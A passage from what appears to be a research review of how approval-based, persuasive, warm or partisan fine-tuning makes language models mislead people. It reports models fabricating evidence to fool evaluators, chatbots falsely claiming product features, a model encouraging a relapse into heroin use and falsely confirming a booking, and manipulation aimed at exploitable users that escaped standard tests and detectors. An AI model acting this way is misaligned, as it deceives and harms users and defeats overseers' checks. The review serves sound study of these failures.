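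The last column gives the false-positive rate on only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had just two answers, so both versions had chosen the same wrong one. Apart from chance, the rise of about 24 percentage points must therefore come from the arguments. Few other results isolate the persuasiveness of the text so well.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether carelessness or a few unusually gullible evaluators could explain the rise in errors. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of readers in the two question setups and for 90% of programmers. With only ten programmers, their result just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

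Both the baseline and the trained question-answering model invented evidence. The baseline's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and in one case its argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer, and the invented evidence supported it. One evaluator, shown statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Some of this change is ordinary competence, since coherence also improves arguments for correct answers. But training also removed incoherence that could have warned evaluators when an answer was wrong.

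The programs changed in a similar way, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One trained program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the baseline's attempt at the same problem.

A control experiment kept PPO but rewarded correctness according to the answer key instead of approval. On a subset of 160 items per task, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. PPO alone is therefore not enough to make a model's text so misleading. The control shows less about how to train honest arguments, because the correctness reward for questions did not depend on the argument. The resulting explanations were generally unconvincing, and readers often answered that they were unsure.

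Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. They conclude that methods developed on deliberately planted deception may not work on deception that emerges by accident. Another possibility is that the model had no internal record that its programs were wrong, in which case there was no deception to detect.

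### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

A test of honesty is better when the assistant has the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an online shop where a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could see at most their prices. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It asked for a particular feature, decided what, if anything, to buy, and compared the service in two conversations. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,000 of these comparisons. The paper calls this RLHF, although all the feedback came from a model rather than from people.

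Liang and colleagues scored each outcome for the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If two vacuum cleaners have the required filter, at $302 and $363, a customer who buys the more expensive one scores 0.83. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, so the customers would have been better off buying nothing. Ratings and benefit also diverged for restaurant and course recommendations.

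In a follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what these chatbots had learned to say. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied only the chatbot's information about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often the Llama-3-8B chatbot claimed that the product had that feature.

| The chatbot's information | Before training | After training |
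|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Llama-2-7B chatbot's rate of false claims about products that lacked the feature rose from 18.8% to 70.9%. The Llama-3-8B chatbot's rate rose almost sixfold, whereas El and Zou's single round could at most double a rate, so this training applied much more optimisation pressure.

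The title borrows Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth, which DeVilling also used. To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues asked the chatbot separately whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the chatbot told customers. The index is near 0 if the chatbot always says what it believes or always says the opposite. It rose by 0.285 after training. The chatbot's beliefs had changed less than its claims, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

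This is better evidence for DeVilling's view than his own transcripts, but it doesn't show complete indifference, because the trained chatbot still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it. A chatbot that says yes to nearly everything will also score close to 1 on the index whatever it believes, and saying yes that often fits a strong preference for good news at least as well as it fits indifference to the facts. The question about the chatbot's belief allowed only yes or no, even when the correct answer was that the information didn't specify.

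### Four kinds of misleading language

*Machine Bullshit* also contains the most direct before-and-after evidence on how such training changes political wording. The paper used OpenAI's o3-mini to check replies on three benchmarks for four kinds of misleading language. The first benchmark was the shop, and the second, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. The third, on politics, combines statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thousands of prompts about political opinions, and questions about American conspiracy theories. The table shows the reported increases in misleading language after training.

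| Kind of language | Definition | Shop | General assistants | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive-sounding text without substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Paltering | Literally true statements, selected to mislead | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

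Unverified claims are close to fabrication, and empty rhetoric is close to puffery. Paltering is the hardest to catch because it can mislead even when each sentence is true. One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the three models had one. Before training, the chatbot named both and recommended the cheaper, at $302. After training, it recommended the third model, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", although its filter type was unspecified. It mentioned the $302 model only as a more expensive alternative and didn't say that it had a HEPA filter.

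The paper reports these increases as percentages without saying whether they are percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points are more likely, because the 55.6 increase in unverified claims is close to the result of the controlled test above. In that test, false or unsupported claims about the feature rose by 56 to 64 points, which is a relative increase of 300% or more. The difference matters most for politics, because a 4% relative increase in something that appears in a fifth of replies would add it to fewer than one reply in a hundred.

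The chatbots were trained only on shopping conversations, so the changes in their political replies are a side effect. This makes the changes notable but also explains why they are small. They are weak evidence of what would happen if users rated political answers. For comparison, Liang and colleagues found that adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions raised empty rhetoric from 4% to 36% and paltering from 0% to 19% in a larger Llama model, without any further training.

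None of the four categories measures partisan or emotive language, and the largest increase in the political results, in weasel words, may even reflect less partisanship. The judge's instructions list "some", "might" and "could" as signs of evasion, along with anonymous authorities such as "experts believe". On a disputed political question, "some economists think the tax would reduce employment" can be the accurate answer, and a blunter sentence could be more partisan and less true. The political results therefore support the claim that approval training made this model vaguer about politics, but they don't show whether it made the model take sides.

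The judge's reliability also varies by category. Ten people assessed each of 30 BullshitEval conversations for each kind of language, and they barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The judge matched the majority verdict on 90% of conversations for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words, and 70% for the other two categories. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, the judge always matched their verdict.

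The people saw only the conversation, so they may have missed paltering that depended on what the assistant had left out. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their verdicts, and 89% to 96% of those verdicts matched the judge's, depending on the category. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the reasoning probably influenced the verdicts. All these checks used BullshitEval, so the judge's reliability on political replies is untested.

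In the shop, the outcomes provide a check that does not depend on anyone's definition of misleading language. After training, paltering flagged by the judge was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the customer's score, compared with 0.49 before training. For unverified claims, the association was similar at both points (0.58 and 0.53). These figures come from a regression on simulated customers, and they may exaggerate the harm done by the wording itself, because paltering is probably most common when a suitable product is expensive or missing.

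### Asking for the rating after the purchase

If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a vacuum cleaner suits her needs, she has no reason to give it a low rating until she opens the box and discovers the problem. Hindsight feedback delays the rating until the outcome is known, either from experience or from a simulation.

In the shop, the customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K resolution, and the rating comes afterwards. Because this model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can influence what the customer buys but can't improve the rating by making the product sound better than it is. With immediate feedback, the customer has to predict the outcome herself, and the chatbot can distort her prediction. That distortion creates the kind of gap between apparent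 and true value that Lang and colleagues describe in their theory.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with both kinds of feedback, using PPO and DPO. Ratings and customer scores in the table are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Average rating | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
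| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The timing of the rating affected the customer's score several times more than the choice of algorithm did. With immediate ratings, PPO did more harm than DPO, leaving the score 0.20 points lower. Delaying the rating raised the score by 0.69 points with DPO and 0.89 with PPO, which removed the difference between the algorithms.

PPO's extra harm may come from its continued sampling of new outputs, as the theory suggests. It may also come from stronger optimisation, which the comparison did not control for. The two ratings are almost the same, but both are so close to the maximum that the strength of optimisation could still have differed.

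The simulation didn't need to be very good. PPO still produced a positive customer score (0.12) when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots, both trained with DPO, the first on immediate ratings and the second on hindsight. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

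Real people, as well as simulated ones, gave high ratings to a chatbot that misled them, and a developer could not have used their immediate ratings to tell which chatbot was honest. They were in an unusually weak position to judge, though, because they could not look up the products, had to choose from fixed questions, and were not making real purchases. The study also had no group that used the baseline chatbot, so it compares two kinds of training but does not show how much either changed the chatbot.

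Hindsight works when the person giving the rating experiences the consequences of a false statement. A buyer soon notices a missing filter, but a weak hinge may take a year to fail. Most readers of a political answer will never find out whether it misled them about a tax, and a simulation can't show them without a reliable source of facts, such as a shop's product list. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they would not have lowered their rating of a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product.

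### Feedback from users the model can recognise

The shop chatbot could only mislead customers about a product, but users who ask for advice on their lives or politics may reward a chatbot for much more harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings. The users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, asked for a booking, asked whether to try something risky, or raised a political topic.

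In each round, the latest version of the model held conversations, simulated users rated them, and KTO trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Williams and colleagues call this reinforcement learning. KTO is a preference optimisation method, but the procedure resembles reinforcement fine-tuning in that it scores new outputs in every round. In preliminary experiments, a version of expert iteration, which amounts to repeated rejection fine-tuning, gave similar results, which suggests that the feedback was the main cause.

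The starting model behaved well in nearly all the conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, a chef recovering from heroin addiction says he is tempted to use the drug before a critic's visit, and the trained model calls a small hit "a great idea". In another, the booking system returns an error and an instruction not to give false information, but the model tells the user that the table is booked. This is a clear case of deception because the correct information was in the model's context.

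In the political setting, the model produced partisan content that matched the user's views, as expected when the reward is user approval. It inferred each user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. When one user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary for change, the trained model praised Stalin for crushing opposition. No one had assigned it that position, and the same training would favour the opposite answer for a user with the opposite view.

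These results depend on which replies users reward. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and their simulated users rewarded harmful replies. They accept that most people in real conversations about addiction would not. So they also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful validation. The model, which had access to notes on each user's character, learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and give the rest sensible advice. Given the same message from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, the model told him to assert his dominance when the notes described him as gullible, but suggested exploring the causes of his anger when they described him as independent.

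Such a small minority can matter because fine-tuning objectives define the best output separately for each prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the other 98% make the relevant examples rarer but do not reduce the reward for misleading someone in the minority. The notes in this experiment were fairly explicit, and in some follow-up tests with subtler clues the models had a little more trouble telling users apart.

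Rare, targeted harm is also easy to miss. A developer who read 100 random conversations from this population would have about a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users. Standard tests also failed to detect it. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. On one of the sycophancy tests, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 before training (higher is worse). Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the baseline. Such tests include neither the situations used in training nor the notes about the user that the model received there.

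Adding standard safety data to training made the scores more misleading. The therapy model trained this way scored 0.06 on the same test, apparently better than the baseline, but it did not behave much better in therapy conversations than it did without the safety data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data reduced harm in some settings but encouraged subtler manipulation in others.

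When paid annotators provide the feedback, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general, such as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study. Users' feedback can come with their history, their stated opinions and whatever the assistant has stored about them, which gives the model much more information to exploit. How often real users reward an assistant for misleading them is harder to study in a laboratory. The best evidence comes from released systems, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back and the assistant that Meta trained on people's reactions.

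## Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive, warm or partisan text

Supervised fine-tuning does not reward a model for pleasing an audience, so any harm must come from the examples, the training process or the way the model generalises. The theoretical result that a model takes on its examples' habits covers only prompts like those in the training set. An assistant trained on sales pitches for headphones will also receive questions about vaccines, and the loss does not specify how it should answer them.

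### Benign arguments and harmful claims

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether training a model on harmless arguments makes it argue for harmful claims that nobody asked it to defend. They started with 1,294 claim-argument pairs on 56 mild topics, which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2024, and removed the 280 with deliberately deceptive arguments. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the remaining 1,014 pairs to answer each claim with its argument.

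Chang and colleagues tested the model on a modified version of the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a benchmark from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). APE has 100 claims in each of six categories, which range from harmless facts to acts such as torture. A language model plays a user who doubts the claim, and a judge decides whether the tested model's reply tries to persuade the user of it. They deleted the original instruction to persuade the user, so their version measures unprompted attempts.

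The table shows how often the first reply argued for the claim. The last column comes from a separate run that trained the same baseline on stereotypically evil replies.

| Kind of claim | Baseline | After benign arguments | After evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

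The rise on conspiracy theories is far too large to be due to chance. The other two increases after benign training are less certain. If the test used each claim once, a change from 0 to 4 in 100 would occur by chance about one time in eight, and a change from 25 to 33 about one time in five. Chang and colleagues trained one model once, on one dataset.

An attempt at persuasion is not necessarily deceptive. The baseline tried to persuade doubtful users of harmless facts 91% of the time, as an honest assistant should, and training on the evil replies cut that rate to 6%. The judge scores only the conversation, so the results don't show whether an attempt changed anyone's beliefs. Finding out whether a model trained to promote conspiracy theories convinces readers would take an experiment on people. The judge can also misjudge what counts as an attempt. In Kowal and colleagues' check of the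 original benchmark, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 84% of messages overall and 77% of those about plainly harmful acts. Chang and colleagues did not repeat the check for their version.

Their examples suggest that the rise came from the trained model taking sides more often. The baseline usually gave balanced replies that acknowledged several views, while the trained model took a definite side, as every argument in its training data does. For example, when a user defended legal limits on AI, the trained model replied that such limits "can stifle progress and limit creativity". The judge counts only arguments for the claim, so its count would rise if a model took sides more often, even if the model also argued against more conspiracy theories. The result therefore doesn't show that the model came to favour conspiracy theories, but it does show that more of its replies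 defended them, which is bad for the users who receive those replies.

Chang and colleagues also tried to produce unprompted persuasion without changing the model's weights. They used activation steering, in which researchers find a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait and add it while the model writes. They steered the model towards evil, sycophancy, hallucination and persuasion, building the persuasion pattern from 36 pairs of APE replies with and without persuasion attempts. Steering produced the intended personas but did not reliably increase attempts. With single-layer steering, the hallucination pattern raised the rate of attempts on conspiracy theories only from 24% to 28%. On plainly harmful claims, the rate was 0% with the evil pattern and 82% after fine-tuning on evil replies. Steering at other strengths might have worked, so the comparison doesn't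 prove that only fine-tuning can have this effect.

A more serious gap is that the study did not compare the model trained on benign arguments with a control trained on a similar number of non-persuasive texts. Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from persuasive writing and how much from fine-tuning in general.

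### Warmer wording, more errors

Research on warmth includes such a control. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their exact meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o.

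The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original error rates. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average rise on any of the four tests in their ordinary form.

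The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user had said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In the study's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the error, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. Training on the benign arguments had the opposite effect on Qwen, which contradicted users more readily. Both kinds of training produced false or harmful content, but a sycophancy test would detect only the effect of the warmth training.

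As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained three of the models on them. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original's to 13 below it. The cold models were significantly more accurate than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, included cold versions of only two models, and the journal version added GPT-4o. The open models were trained with identical settings for both styles, so fine-tuning by itself cannot explain the warm versions' additional errors. GPT-4o's cold version needed a lower learning rate, so that comparison is slightly less well controlled.

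A general loss of ability does not explain the errors well either. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smaller Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

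It is less clear that the models went beyond their training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals, and their definition of warm language includes validating what the user says. If GPT-4o softened even a modest share of corrections when it rewrote the replies, the trained models could have learned to do the same by imitation. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, although less consistently than training did. The models therefore seem to associate warmth with agreement even before warmth training, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

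### Partisan answers about economics

The effects of political training data can spread in the same way. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found that a small number of ideological examples on one topic shifted a model's views on unrelated topics. In a more tightly controlled study, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, and measured each model's change from the baseline. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose and confined to economics.

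One measure used 85 prompts that probe hard-right views and 85 that probe hard-left views. A judge scored each reply from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training made replies to hard-left and hard-right prompts more extreme by about the same amount. Many of these prompts push for extreme content, so some of the increase probably comes from the model resisting less, whichever way it is pushed. Graham and colleagues therefore looked separately at eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?". The baseline gave no extreme answers to these, while the right-leaning economics model gave them in 28% of samples. A model trained on 100 chatty answers about music, written in the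 voice of a conservative country fan, gave extreme answers in 51%.

Their measure of political lean shows the direction of the training more clearly. Training on right-leaning answers about economics moved the model's answers to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and medicine, and training on left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. The same pattern appeared in multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. Training on the balanced answers also shifted the model somewhat to the right, so the effect of the right-leaning answers is smaller, and that of the left-leaning answers larger, when measured against that control instead of the baseline.

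Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the baseline's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Replies shifted in the same direction, but much less. This suggests that GPT-4.1 had already learned from ordinary writing which opinions tend to go together, and that fine-tuning strengthened the association. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a possible mechanism in four small open models. About 4% of the units examined responded strongly to political training on all six of the study's topics. Copying the activity of these units from a right-leaning model into the baseline moved its answers to the right across topics. Freezing the units during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so these units cannot be the whole explanation.

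Such associations do not always follow the expected political lines. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become liberal and the second conservative. Both models' political answers differed substantially from the baseline's, but they usually shifted in similar ways and without a clear partisan lean. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, readers could easily have misattributed any conservative-looking answers to its team preference.

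One of Graham and colleagues' datasets contains 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for dietary supplements. Every claim has research support, but the text emphasises the favourable evidence and ends by urging the reader to buy. After training on it, GPT-4.1's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The training did not reward sales. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant on accurate marketing copy could therefore make it less likely to correct a customer's mistaken beliefs about health.

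### Training a model to write less propaganda

Preference optimisation can also teach a political slant. *PoliTune* (2024) used DPO on right-leaning preference data and moved a Llama model to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which trains models to speak as political parties, adds a DPO stage after SFT, arguing that DPO should change a model more deeply. According to the paper, SFT makes partisan text more likely but leaves an underlying tendency towards neutrality that can resurface under hostile questioning, whereas DPO also makes neutral answers less likely. The paper has not tested this claim by comparing the two.

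*When Agents Persuade* did compare them, with the preference reversed. The researchers built 1,000 pairs of articles, each with a propagandistic and an ordinary version of the same thesis. One version was a real news article, and Llama 3.1 wrote the other. SFT used only the ordinary versions, while DPO and ORPO also used the propaganda as the rejected text. ORPO combines imitation and preference in one loss:

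−log p(y_win | x) − λ log σ( log [ odds(y_win | x) / odds(y_lose | x) ] ),

where the odds are p/(1 − p), calculated from the text's average probability per word or word fragment, and λ sets the weight of the preference. The first term is ordinary SFT. The second pushes the model to favour the ordinary article over the propaganda, without reference to the baseline's probabilities.

The researchers then asked each model to write propaganda about 250 new theses, using a request they had kept out of the training data.

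| Model | Articles classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

SFT did better than DPO on the first measure and about as well on the second, so penalising the unwanted text was not enough to make DPO stronger than SFT. ORPO's advantage suggests that combining imitation with a penalty works well, but the study did not equalise optimisation pressure across the methods.

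On the first measure, the SFT and ORPO models had little room left to improve. The same classifier flagged 14.4% of the articles that the baseline wrote when asked for ordinary, non-propagandistic text, so some of the remaining flags are probably false alarms. Two people who read 50 of the ORPO articles without knowing the classifier's verdicts found one piece of propaganda between them, which also suggests false alarms. The technique counts are rougher because the detector reads one sentence at a time and tends to flag any mention of "our state" as flag-waving, including one in a prayer for the state after an earthquake.

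SFT thus cut propaganda sharply in this study, although the same kind of training had made Qwen argue for conspiracy theories unprompted more often. The effect depended on the training examples, as it did when Wei and colleagues' clean courtroom games reduced their prosecutors' use of misaligned tactics. *When Agents Persuade* also shows why a developer might prefer training to a written rule. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o not to produce propaganda and then asked for some, the classifier still flagged 99% of its articles. Their fine-tuned models had learned to respond to such a request with an ordinary article, but the study did not test whether they also used less loaded language in political writing that wasn't requested as propaganda.

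## Experiments that measure effects on people

Researchers trained and tested most of the persuasive models described so far with simulated audiences. Experiments on people can check whether similar training changes real opinions and whether it reduces accuracy.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with adults in the United Kingdom. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants first rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the number of points by which their final ratings exceeded those of a control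 group, which had no persuasive conversation.

### Copying persuasive conversations or choosing persuasive replies

The second experiment compared two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's belief. The researchers tested each method alone, both together and neither, on Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The baselines were the same models fine-tuned on ordinary conversations.

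At each turn, the model talking to the participant wrote 12 candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. This is the selection step of rejection fine-tuning without the fine-tuning, since the reward model did not change the talking model's weights. Hackenburg and colleagues call it "post-training", which makes it easy to mistake for reinforcement fine-tuning. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 12 replies moves each reply at most about 1.6 from the baseline in KL distance, compared with 0.19 for El and Zou's choice between two texts.

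The researchers also used the reward model with finished models from OpenAI and xAI, which they could not train with SFT. In the third experiment, the reward model chose among 20 replies instead of 12. The table gives the persuasive effect in points.

| Model (experiment) | Baseline | SFT | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion (second) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama, 405 billion (second) | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
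| GPT-3.5 (second) | 8.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second) | 8.6 | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4.5 (second) | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third) | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok 3 (third) | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 (third) | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (third) | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

The reward model made the smaller Llama model 51% more persuasive, enough to match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had no detectable effect, probably because how much someone's opinion shifts depends on the person as well as the conversation. Picking the conversations with the largest shifts partly picks the participants who were easiest to persuade, which teaches a model little about how to persuade.

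To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every checkable claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated with the automated scores at 0.84. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for claims by other models. The next table shows the average effect of each method. The accuracy column leaves out conversations that contained no checkable claims.

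| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Checkable claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama models | +0.3 | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, finished models (second experiment) | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.2 |
| Reward model, finished models (third experiment) | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

For the Llama models, using a reward model to choose replies by their predicted effect on belief lowered accuracy, while imitating successful conversations raised it. The drop was small, about two more inaccurate claims per hundred, but it comes from a randomised comparison in which only the method of choosing replies differed. For the finished models, the changes in accuracy could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less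 to choose from.

SFT may have raised accuracy because many of the conversations in the pool came from GPT-4o, whose August 2024 version made more accurate claims than the small Llama model did. If the two methods' effects on accuracy add up, as their effects on persuasion roughly do, a Llama model with both would be more persuasive than its baseline and about 2.7 percentage points more accurate. The accuracy gained from SFT would then more than offset the accuracy lost by selecting for persuasion.

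The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues predict a smaller gain, 1.6 points, from training a model with ten times as much computing power. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower, a drop more than five times as large as the one the reward model caused. The researchers attribute the difference between the versions to OpenAI's fine-tuning, but they could not observe how OpenAI did it, so the comparison cannot show which objective was responsible.

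### Facts persuaded better than stories or moral appeals

In each conversation, the model also received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic instructions were only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective were to present facts and evidence, especially facts the person was unlikely to know, and to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". These produced an average effect of 10.6 points across the experiments, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions.

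Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the basic instructions, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the person's own views. Storytelling never did significantly better than the basic instructions in the first two experiments. A debating style, which could include appeals to populism and national greatness, usually helped, and it beat the factual style by about half a point in one set of conversations.

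The more persuasive strategies also produced more checkable claims. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77. The interval around that correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain. The researchers also randomised the instructions, not the claims themselves, so the factual instructions may have changed the argument's novelty and tone as well as the number of facts.

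When models made more claims, a larger share of them was usually inaccurate. With the factual instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%, which works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

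Here the error rate rose along with the number of errors, whereas El and Zou's social media posts suggested that errors multiply at a constant rate. A model probably uses its most reliable facts first and turns to less reliable ones when it needs 25 facts.

The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of this search for facts rather than a cause of the persuasion. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers had adjusted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. This did not increase persuasion compared with the ordinary factual instructions (the estimate was −0.7 points, within the range of chance). However, it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about how persuasive more frequent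 lying would be.

None of these measures counts emotive or partisan language, so the experiments cannot show whether the reward model chose more of it. The comparison of strategies suggests that if a training reward depended on how far people's political opinions moved, and the model already had a range of styles, the reward should favour dense factual argument over emotional stories. This prediction applies to current models in this format. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that storytelling and deep canvassing may work better for human persuaders than for AI, for example because people see AI as less empathic.

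### Adding preference optimisation to persuasive SFT

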